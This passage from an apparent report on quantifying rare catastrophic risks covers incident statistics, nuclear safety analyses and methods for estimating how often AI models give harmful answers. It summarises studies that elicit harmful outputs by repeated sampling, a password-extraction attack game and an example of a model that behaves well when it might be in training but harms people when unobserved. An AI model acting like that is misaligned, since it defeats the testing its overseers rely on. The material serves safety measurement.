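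The method assumes that small events and catastrophes come from the same distribution. With more than 150 small events and only four catastrophes, the small ones largely determine the fit, and the test could easily miss a different pattern among the catastrophes. The assumption would fail if large events had a mechanism that small ones lack, such as malware that spreads by itself or a state attack on many suppliers at once. It could also fail if people's responses to large events keep them smaller than a power law predicts. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, for example, companies that had not been hit switched off their computers when they heard about it.

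A single curve can fail to fit both small and large events, as it does for deaths from violence. According to Fagan and colleagues, the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson described these deaths with two power laws, one with an exponent of about 2.4 for everything from murders to events with about 1,000 deaths, and another with an exponent of 1.5 for larger events. If an analyst had fitted only the smaller events and extended that curve to 10 million deaths, they would have estimated a chance of about 1 in 400,000 that an event above 1,000 deaths would also exceed 10 million. Under the second power law, the chance is 1 in 100, about 4,000 times higher.

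Events that look alike at first can also end very differently. Clauset left civil wars out of his data because they have different causes and fewer of them become very large, although including them would have made his sample about four times larger. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared how the number of deaths changes from year to year within civil and interstate wars. They found no significant difference overall, but civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, whereas interstate wars can keep escalating. Since 1946, the average interstate war has killed about 93,000 people in battle, and the average civil war about 21,000.

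Before pooling incidents, an operator should ask what would stop a small incident from becoming a large one, and whether it would do so at every company. If nine companies limit the damage by rolling out updates in stages and a tenth updates all its customers at once, losses at the nine provide little evidence about the tail of the tenth's losses.

### Models of how the harm happens

Engineers often estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into steps that have occurred before. The nuclear industry calls this *probabilistic safety analysis*. The engineer lists events that could start an accident, works out which safeguards would have to fail for each to cause harm, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. *Precursors*, incidents in which some but not all of the safeguards failed, provide data for these steps.

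The operator could analyse the accident in which a faulty update costs thirty customers 10 million dollars each. Suppose the operator sends out 100 updates a year, 2 percent are faulty and testing misses a tenth of the faulty ones. One faulty update then gets past testing every five years on average. If the staged rollout fails to stop 1 in 20 of these, the accident happens about once a century and adds 3 million dollars a year to the expected harm. The operator can count faulty updates in its logs, but so few get past testing that it would need drills to estimate how often the rollout fails to stop them.

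Multiplying probabilities this way requires each one to be conditional on the failures before it. A rushed release, for example, might weaken both the testing and the rollout. If the rollout fails for half of the faulty updates that get past testing, the accident happens once a decade and adds 30 million dollars a year, as much as the operator's naive estimate for all its losses. Errors in the individual probabilities also multiply, as do errors in the rate and the mean severity.

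Nuclear power has enough history to compare such calculations with actual accidents. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a page from the antinuclear campaign group WISE International, quotes a count of 23 core-melt accidents, 32 times as many as engineers had calculated. Human error caused 17 of them. The other six amount to one every 2,461 reactor-years, still more than eight times the calculated frequency.

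These figures imply about 14,800 reactor-years of operation, for which the engineers' calculation would have predicted about 0.7 core melts. For six accidents, the exact 95 percent interval for the expected number is 2.2 to 13.1, or about three to eighteen times the prediction, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the result depends on which accidents we count. With only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, the interval would be 0.62 to 8.77, which just includes the prediction.

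Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, analyse the dollar costs of 175 nuclear incidents and accidents instead of using engineering models. These costs include cleanup, lost property and 6 million dollars for each death, according to an earlier version of the paper (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015). That version also states that statistical studies have almost universally found that safety analysis dramatically underestimates the risk.

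The earlier version also describes two replies from nuclear specialists. One is that the method is sound but most analyses have a limited scope, often covering only normal operation or failures that start inside the plant. Such an analysis can be correct for the accidents it covers and still leave out a disaster that starts with a tsunami, as Fukushima did. This is a fair defence of the method, but an incomplete analysis gives only a lower limit on the plant's total risk, and only if its individual probabilities aren't too high.

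The other reply is that past accidents say little about present reactors because the industry learns from each one. After Three Mile Island, for example, plants introduced full-scale control room simulators and new emergency procedures. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers find stable patterns in losses even though their customers also learn. They also test for changes directly. Learning is visible in the rate of accidents costing more than 20 million dollars, which fell significantly after Chernobyl and has since stayed at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or roughly one a year worldwide.

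After Three Mile Island, the median cost of an event fell to less than a third of its earlier level, but the tail of the severity distribution became much heavier, with a ξ of 1.7 to 2. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Wheatley and colleagues estimate an even chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, assuming the industry's response to Fukushima has made no difference. They had too little data since 2011 to measure the response's effect.

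They also suspect that the worst accidents form a separate class, which they call *dragon-kings*. On a logarithmic scale of radiation released, four accidents cluster far above the level expected from the smaller ones. The test's p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence because it comes from only 15 accidents. If the cluster is real, small nuclear incidents are a poor guide to large ones, and a model of how an accident gets out of control is more useful than a longer list of minor failures.

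With a ξ this high, the mean cost depends on the cap assumed for a single accident. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima did, Wheatley and colleagues estimate an average loss of about 1.5 billion dollars a year for the world's reactors. If the worst possible accident costs ten times as much, the average is about 5.5 billion. They consider losses of tens of trillions of dollars conceivable if an accident made a city such as New York or Zurich uninhabitable. An engineering model could also help set the cap, by estimating how far contamination from a particular plant could spread and what it would reach.

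### Structured judgment

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a method for cases with no tight cap, no comparable set of smaller incidents and no reliable model. They focus on harms from advanced AI systems. They argue that the difficulty in risk analysis is usually in assigning probabilities to a known list of events, whereas for these systems the list itself is incomplete.

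One method separates imagining a catastrophe from estimating its probability and cost. A group writes detailed scenarios, including what would cause the harm and what might limit it. Insurance underwriters then estimate each scenario's probability and losses. Decision-makers combine the results into summary figures, and the process repeats with new scenarios.

An exercise in American terrorism insurance is a model for part of this process. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specified 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium, 100 pounds of TNT and the direction of the wind. With these details, an insurer can look up which of its customers are in the affected area. The government did not ask for the probability of an attack, which is much harder to estimate.

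The detail also makes the probability harder to estimate. The chance of a bomb at exactly that corner and that time is practically zero, so an underwriter has to decide what wider class of attacks the scenario represents. Including any radioactive attack on an American city will give a much higher probability than including only attacks on central Atlanta. If the scenarios overlap, adding their probabilities counts some events twice.

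Carpenter and colleagues describe total harm by separating rate from severity, as in the analysis of the operator's record. They then divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios moves events from the third group into the second, where underwriters can assess them. Under assumptions about the costs of writing and assessing scenarios, their mathematical model gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than past events alone. It also supports keeping the writers and underwriters independent of each other. They acknowledge that the method can't remove the deep uncertainty about events nobody has imagined.

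The operator could use the same method for its faulty update. Suppose underwriters put the yearly chance of the 300 million dollar accident between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. The accident would then add between 0.3 and 15 million dollars a year to the expected harm. This range resembles a confidence interval but has no guaranteed coverage, because δ can only express how confident the underwriters are, whereas in a guarantee within a factor it follows from stated assumptions about the data. The operator can conclude only that the contribution to expected harm is within this range if the true probability is within the underwriters' range and their estimate of the loss is right.

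The judgments can still be tested if there are many of them. Suppose the underwriters assess fifty independent scenarios and give each a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year. One of the fifty should then happen about every 20 years. If the true chances were ten times higher, one would happen about every two years, and the chance of a decade without any would be less than 1 percent. A decade without any would therefore be good evidence against a tenfold underestimate of the total rate, but very weak evidence about any single scenario, because an event with a true chance of 1 in 100 a year is absent from about 90 percent of decades. If one scenario accounts for most of the expected harm, an error in its probability could greatly distort the estimate of total harm without the test detecting it.

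Events missing from the list are harder to allow for. The operator could have two groups write scenarios separately and see how many appear on both lists. If the lists hardly overlap, there are probably many more scenarios to find. A large overlap is only weak evidence that the lists are complete, since both groups may have missed the same events for the same reasons. To put an upper limit on the total expected harm, the operator also needs a limit on the expected harm from events neither group imagined. If it assumes that such events cost at most 10 billion dollars each and happen at most once in 1,000 years on average, that limit is 10 million dollars a year. The assumed maximum cost may have a physical basis, but the assumed frequency is a guess, and changing it to once in 100 years would raise the limit to 100 million dollars a year.

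## Rare failures of AI systems

The operator has to wait for its next incident, but a company testing an AI model can run the model again whenever it wants. It can estimate how often the model's answers are harmful by counting, which requires enough runs but no condition on a tail. An estimate that is within 50 percent of the true rate, with 90 percent probability, requires ten harmful answers. Getting ten takes about 100,000 runs if one answer in 10,000 is harmful and about ten billion if one in a billion is. Ten billion runs are too expensive for most tests, but people send billions of queries to language models every day, so failures this rare still happen in use. Researchers have found methods that need far fewer runs, but each again requires a condition that is hard to check.

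Running each query only once can miss many failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they first generated one answer by choosing the most likely next word at every step, then drew 10,000 answers at random.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one run | Requests with at least one in 10,000 runs |
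|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column may be too high, because another language model judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged 2 in every 100,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer to 18 percent of the requests. That would account for all of Olmo's figure, but not for the figures of the other four models.

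### Extrapolating from near misses

A test in which nothing went wrong is still informative if the tester can measure how close each query came to a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. They convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Then they take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ:

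ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative.

About one query in n scores as high as the worst of n queries, so setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

This is a threshold fit like those the operator tried, except that it assumes an exponential tail for the scores.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the line predicts 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. The tester would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer in 1,000 runs, yet the forecast is that the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 will produce one a tenth of the time.

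Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most of the experiments, the behavior was producing one particular harmful sentence, because a single pass through the tested model gives its exact probability. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability of eliciting the behavior among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

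The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent when Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a lognormal fit to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent that were within a factor of ten, the other 28 percent were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues counted harmful answers directly. The worst queries drew harmful answers much more often in that experiment, and the average error was only a factor of 1.5.

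Tiny risks can also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk. With 1,000 test queries, their average error was a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the lognormal forecast.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) names two conditions that the forecast needs. The first is a *log-linear tail*, meaning that the line stays nearly straight all the way to deployment scale, which it doesn't if the scores follow a normal, lognormal or power-law distribution. The second is a *representative test set*, which has to contain the kinds of input that will score highest in deployment. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts has a 99 percent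 chance of containing none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred.

The experiments on dangerous substances made the second condition easy to meet, because one model following one instruction generated all the test and deployment queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users start asking in new ways.

### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of input

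Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, for a large test set, the error in forecasting the highest score has three parts and a remainder. The remainder is negligible for some tails, including the exponential and lognormal, but not for power laws.

*Noise* comes from fitting a line to a few random scores. Its distribution differs between models only in scale. Even if the tail is exactly exponential, a slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of its value. In the example above, a slope a third lower or higher would change the forecast for 100,000 queries from 10 percent to 2.6 or 23 percent. With ten scores, noise makes forecasts slightly too high on average, because the highest test score is usually rarer than the standard ranking formula implies.

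*Curvature* is the bend in the tail. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster than the line as queries get rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly. *Missing kinds of input* always lower the forecast, because the line then describes only the milder kinds.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

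In one example, a forecast based on 250 test prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude) for the worst of 2,050 other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum chose this example to show a large error, and it was the ninth largest underestimate among 40 sets of prompts. Still, the error is striking for a deployment only eight times the size of the test. Real users write about many subjects, which may explain why forecasts for their prompts were too low more often than those for the dangerous substances.

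Such errors can occur even when test and deployment inputs match closely. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by two standard measures of distance and still differ by any amount at a large enough deployment size. This happens because a tiny share of very high scores barely changes a distribution, which is also the reason behind the Bahadur–Savage theorem.

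### Making the condition true

To make the forecast accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum *fine-tune* the model, which means training a finished model further. At each step they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

This was tested on a *password game*, in which a language model has to keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. About 1 prompt in 300 comes from an automated attack and is far more dangerous than the rest. The setup is designed to violate the second condition, since a test set of 44 prompts contains no such attack 87 percent of the time, while a simulated deployment of 891 prompts contains about three.

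Forecasts of harm can become more accurate while the harm becomes more likely. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses a score to adjust the model only when doing so would lower that score.

With this safeguard, training cut the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. In a simulated maze where an agent must avoid traps, the factor was 14, about the same as for ordinary training for higher reward. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of the 40 sets. The errors themselves shrank by factors of roughly 8, 4 and 2.

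This approach is attractive because someone who controls the hazard may be able to impose a tail condition, even though no test on a short record can confirm one. The operator would do this by updating one customer at a time, which rules out a loss from thirty simultaneous failures. The operator knows why that measure works for every future update, whereas training is known to straighten the tail only for inputs like those used in training. Further testing is needed to find out whether it also does so for other inputs.

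The training set, rather than the test set, therefore has to be representative. The password experiment used 33 passwords with 935 prompts each, or about 31,000 prompts. A training set of that size would have a 97 percent chance of containing no examples of a kind of attack that makes up one prompt in a million. Schwarzer and Niekum tested their method only on new sets of the same kinds of inputs they had trained on, and it needs scores for a deployment-sized set before it can start. They expect it to be most useful when a developer needs many later forecasts from small tests.

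Training against a score can also make the score a worse measure of danger. The password score covers only the first word-piece of a reply, so training could have lowered it by moving the leak to a later word. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum generated 8,064 longer replies from both the original and the trained version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, and in 170 of those the leak came only after the first word-piece. The trained model never leaked it. If the replies count as independent, the rule of three puts the trained model's leak rate on those prompts below about 1 in 2,700. This is good evidence that training didn't often move the leak to a later word, but it can't confirm the far smaller probabilities that the scores imply.

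### Importance sampling

When harmful answers are safe to generate in a test, a tester can use *importance sampling*, which makes them more common and then corrects for the change. The tester draws answers from a substitute model that produces each answer x with probability q(x), while the target model would produce it with probability p(x). Each harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and harmless answers count as 0. The average over all the answers is an unbiased estimate of the target model's rate of harmful answers.

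Suppose the target gives a harmful answer in 1 of 10,000 runs and the substitute gives one in half of its runs. If every harmful answer is 5,000 times likelier under the substitute, each counts as 1/5,000. In 500 runs the substitute produces about 250 harmful answers, so the estimate is 250/5,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the target's rate. The relative variance c² is about 1, compared with about 10,000 for ordinary sampling.

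Angell and colleagues build the substitute from the target. They compute the average difference in the model's internal activations between unsafe and safe examples, and add it to the activations as the model writes. They also mix in some of the target's own probabilities or switch back to the target after the first few words, which keeps the weights from varying too much. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

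The method requires that the substitute can produce every answer the target can. Mixing in the target guarantees this formally, but an answer that the substitute gives very rarely will usually still be missing from a short run. Suppose nine tenths of the target's harmful answers are of a kind that the substitute gives only once in 10,000 times. A run of 500 would contain none of that kind 95 percent of the time, and the estimate would then be ten times too low, with nothing in the run to reveal the error. The true c² would be about 8,100, hardly better than ordinary sampling, because a few rare weights would make up most of the average, as with the operator's losses.

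Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only where ordinary sampling still works. Their comparison used 10,000 samples per query, which would contain about ten harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and usually none at 1 in 100,000. They left out queries for which ordinary sampling found nothing. One of their estimates was 5 in a trillion, which no feasible number of ordinary samples could confirm. The method also needs access to the model's weights. It needs a reliable judge too, because it estimates how often the judge flags an answer.

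Even a perfect estimate for one query is little help in predicting harm in deployment. The 5 in a trillion estimate was for a query asking Phi-4 how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, and a harmless-looking rewording raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000.

To account for such variation, Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of many queries and calculated the chance that at least one of n new queries would have a risk above a threshold τ. This chance is 1 − P(Q ≤ τ)ⁿ, where Q is the risk of a random query. The calculation worked well when they used 30 percent of 7,725 reworded queries to predict the other 70 percent, but the predicted set was little more than twice the size of the test set. If P(Q ≤ τ) is simply the share of test queries with risk at or below τ, the formula gives zero for any threshold above the highest risk in the test. Estimating the chance of higher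 risks therefore requires an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Some AI systems fail only on inputs that are too rare to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a system that behaves well whenever it might be in training and causes harm only when it is confident that it isn't. Testers may never find an input that triggers the harmful behavior, but an estimate based on the system's internal workings might still show that such behavior is too likely.

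Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this idea on a problem with known answers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed three small language models, with one, two and four layers, random text from eight simple distributions and asked how often a particular word-piece would be the model's top prediction. They used about 4.3 billion runs to find the true probabilities and selected cases where these were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then allowed each method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs.

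One approach, importance sampling over inputs, changes the text to make the target word-piece more likely and then reweights the results. It works only if the search finds inputs that trigger the output. The other approach records the model's activations just before its prediction, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it requires the two parts to be independent.

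Suppose the rare output needs both parts to be extreme, and each is extreme once in 10,000 runs. The recombined sample gives a probability of 1 in 100 million. If one part being extreme made the other 100 times more likely to be extreme, the true probability would be 1 in a million. Even then, 94 percent of samples of 65,536 runs would contain no run in which both parts were extreme, so the tester would usually see no sign of the dependence. Wu and Hilton choose the parts to be uncorrelated, which is weaker than independence.

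Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, acknowledges that its approach has not yet beaten importance sampling. Its illustration also shows how much an estimate can depend on assuming independence. If a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1 percent of the time, multiplying gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. But if one input in a billion activates all 20 together, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁹. Engineers who multiply the failure rates of a plant's safeguards can underestimate risk in the same way.

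Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombination method tends to overestimate their probability. Their own method approaches the rare event in stages. A probability of 1 in a billion, for example, can be split into nine stages that each have a 1 in 10 chance of success, and a modest sample is enough to estimate each chance. The method generates new activations at every stage from a fitted model of how activations are distributed, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on that model.

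Which method is best depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the penalty p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which depends only on the ratio p/q. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore used the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have, to adjust the estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu instead used a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero. When this penalty treated both kinds of error alike, their method did better than recombination on two of the three small models and about equally well on the third. Recombination could do better when the penalty was much higher for underestimates, because its errors were overestimates.

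### Incidents in the real world

None of these methods applies to harm that depends on how people use a system and what it is connected to. For that, analysts have to rely on records of past incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, one of the larger collections, rates the severity of each incident from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed a version from June 2026 with 1,498 incidents.

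These ratings are *ordinal*, so a 4 is worse than a 3 but the size of the difference is not defined, and a mean severity can't be calculated from the ratings alone. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and ten are rated 5. Suppose a 1 means a loss of 10,000 dollars. The two groups together then cost about 112 million dollars if a 5 means 10 million, and about 100 billion if it means 10 billion. A scale with a top level also gives its worst incidents the same rating however much they differ, which hides the part of the tail that most affects the mean.

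An analyst can still count incidents at or above a given rating. Ten of 1,498 is 0.7 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval of about 0.3 to 1.2 percent if the incidents are independent. But this is a share of reported incidents, and the tracker does not count uses in which nothing went wrong.

Giudici and colleagues measure how unevenly the incidents are spread over the rating levels instead of averaging the ratings. By this measure, environmental harm is the most concentrated category and malicious content the least. This ranking doesn't show which harms should take priority, and Giudici and colleagues warn that high concentration doesn't imply greater severity. Environmental harm scores high because nearly all incidents have the same low rating for it. On a separate measure of how high on the scale direct harms reach, the order of these two categories is reversed.

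Insurers need to estimate both the rate of incidents and their severity in money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that recorded incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350 percent a year. Over the two years, the number of incidents therefore quadrupled, but incidents per use fell by about 80 percent. The report cautions that the data are noisy and cover a short period, and its lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks. Expected harm per use would still have risen if mean severity had grown more than fivefold, and the records are not enough to rule that out.

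Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail is getting thicker. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false statements that it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families have since brought wrongful-death suits. These are single cases, and a growing number of incidents would produce more severe worst cases even if the distribution of severity stayed the same. For example, if the number of incidents doubles every year, the worst incident in a three-year period has a 4/7 (57 percent) chance of falling in the last year.

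Trout and colleagues' argument about mechanisms is stronger. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of customers at once. AI agents, which act with little supervision, can also do more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions. Because the systems change within months, they recommend that insurers use test results alongside past claims when setting prices. Tests can help estimate how often failures happen, but the cost of a failure still depends on what the customer has connected the system to, though an insurer can cap its share of that cost in the contract.

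Some of the serious incidents on record share a cause. Several intrusions by AI agents into real companies in 2026 came from tests run with the same partner, which Meta and Google both named as Irregular. These intrusions are not independent draws, so an analyst should group them by cause before estimating a rate. The relevant exposure is also different from ordinary use, because the rate of such intrusions depends on how many tests companies run and how well they isolate them, not on how often customers use the models.

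## Stating the estimate and reviewing one

People who have to act on a risk estimate often receive it as a single number. If the operator reported only its naive figure of 30 million dollars a year, nobody could tell that one kind of loss missing from the record might double it. A more careful statement separates the figures supported by the record alone from those that also need a further condition.

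The operator should state the rate first, with its interval, and then a lower limit on the mean severity, which holds whatever the tail is like. Any upper figure depends on a condition on the tail, so the operator should name that condition, give its source and recalculate the figure under another condition that it can't rule out. The difference between the two results shows how much the figure depends on the condition.

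### A statement for the twelve-incident record

Suppose an outside valuer estimates that everything an incident could damage is worth 10 billion dollars. With this cap, the operator can calculate an upper limit on the mean severity without assuming anything about the shape of the tail. Let Y be the amount by which a loss falls short of the cap. For twelve independent incidents, the expected value of the product Y₁Y₂…Y₁₂ is the twelfth power of the mean shortfall. By Markov's inequality, the product reaches 20 times its expected value at most 5 percent of the time. So with 95 percent confidence,

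mean shortfall ≥ (Y₁Y₂…Y₁₂/20)^(1/12).

For the operator's record the right-hand side is 7.78 billion dollars, so the mean severity is at most about 2.2 billion. The operator could then write:

> In six years we recorded twelve incidents, which cost 180 million dollars in total, including 110 million for the largest. The rate was 2 incidents a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.0 to 3.5, assuming a constant rate and independent incidents. The mean severity is at least 4.2 million dollars, with 95 percent confidence, however large the worst losses can be. With the lower limit on the rate, this gives an expected harm of at least 4.3 million dollars a year, with at least 92 percent confidence. The record alone sets no upper limit on the mean severity. If no incident can cost more than 10 billion dollars, a cap we took from an outside valuation of the property at risk, the mean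 severity is at most 2.2 billion, with 95 percent confidence. With a cap of 1 billion dollars, the limit would be about 230 million. Our working estimate is a mean severity of 63 million dollars, or 126 million dollars a year. It assumes the 10 billion dollar cap and a power law for losses above 4 million dollars, which we chose because published studies of cyber losses report one. A lognormal curve fits our record about as well and gives 13 million dollars per incident, or 27 million a year, and neither estimate carries a guarantee.

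If the valuer is wrong, the upper limit and the working estimate change, but the rate and the lower limit stay the same. A reader who distrusts the power law can use the lognormal figure without redoing the analysis.

### The chance that the guarantee fails

A 5 percent chance of error is acceptable in a repair budget, but not in a claim that a catastrophe is almost impossible. For a true probability p, Ahn and colleagues put the estimate of a cautious reader, who treats a failed guarantee as a certain catastrophe, at

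δ + (1 − δ)(1 + ε)p.

When p is one in a million, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the result is 0.050001. Their remedy is to keep δ no larger than p. The result then falls to 2.1 in a million when δ equals p, and to 1.2 in a million when δ is a tenth of p. Setting δ equal to p takes only about four times as many trials as setting it to 0.05.

The operator can't collect more incidents, so choosing a smaller δ widens its limits. Lowering the allowed chance of failure to one in a million raises the upper limit on the rate from 3.5 to 6.3 incidents a year, and the upper limit on mean severity from 2.2 to 6.8 billion dollars. The higher severity limit isn't worth using, because a cautious reader could assume that every incident costs the full 10 billion dollars whenever the 95 percent limit fails and still get a figure of only about 2.6 billion. A smaller δ works best for someone who can run more trials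 and wants to show that a risk is very small.

Doubt has the same effect when it comes from an expert's judgment. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who has confidence 1 − x that a safety system fails on at most a fraction y of the occasions when a plant needs it. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the system fails with probability y if the expert is right and every time if the expert is wrong. The overall chance of failure is then x + y − xy. To claim a chance of 1 in 1,000, the expert would need 99.91 percent confidence that the system fails on at most 1 in 10,000 occasions.

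This problem arose in the early 1990s during the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The plan required the software in the reactor's main protection system to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler backup system could justify a stronger claim, and the regulators accepted that figure. Later tests supported it with high confidence.

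Even a short run of successful operation can reduce the effect of such doubt, because it quickly rules out a system that nearly always fails. An expert who is 99 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000 can initially claim only about 1 in 95 in the worst case. After 50 demands without a failure, that figure improves to about 1 in 1,750. This assumes that the demands are typical of real use and that someone would notice any failure. Further successes never bring the figure below 1 in 2,000 unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults.

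### The chance that the argument is wrong

δ measures only the chance of an unlucky sample, and not the chance of a false assumption or an arithmetic mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add this second chance explicitly. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the overall risk about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would be much more likely to have been flawed than sound.

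A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably too low for many arguments. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Long arguments also have more steps that could be wrong. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory took about 30 steps to reach a risk estimate below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent.

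The case for that collider's safety did have a flaw. Physicists had treated the survival of the Earth and stars as evidence that high-energy collisions are harmless, but if such collisions had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it. Two researchers pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. A flawed argument can therefore still reach a safe conclusion, but nobody could have known that this one did before correcting it.

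The chance that a risk estimate rests on a flawed argument can be far larger than the estimate itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the argument had only a one in a billion chance of being wrong, and a disaster had only a one in a billion chance in that case, the total risk would be about 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times the physicist's limit.

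Using several independent arguments reduces the risk of relying on a flawed one. If three arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a billion. Ord and colleagues also recommend repeating calculations independently and having one team look for dangers that another has missed. If a model predicts small accidents as well as catastrophes, an analyst can check its predictions against the small accidents that have happened.

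The operator can use the equation with a specific rival model. The operator's fitted lognormal gives a 1 in 8,600 chance that an incident costs more than a billion dollars, and its fitted power law gives 1 in 100. If the operator thinks the power law has a 10 percent chance of being right and the lognormal 90 percent, the combined chance is about 1 in 900, most of which comes from the power law.

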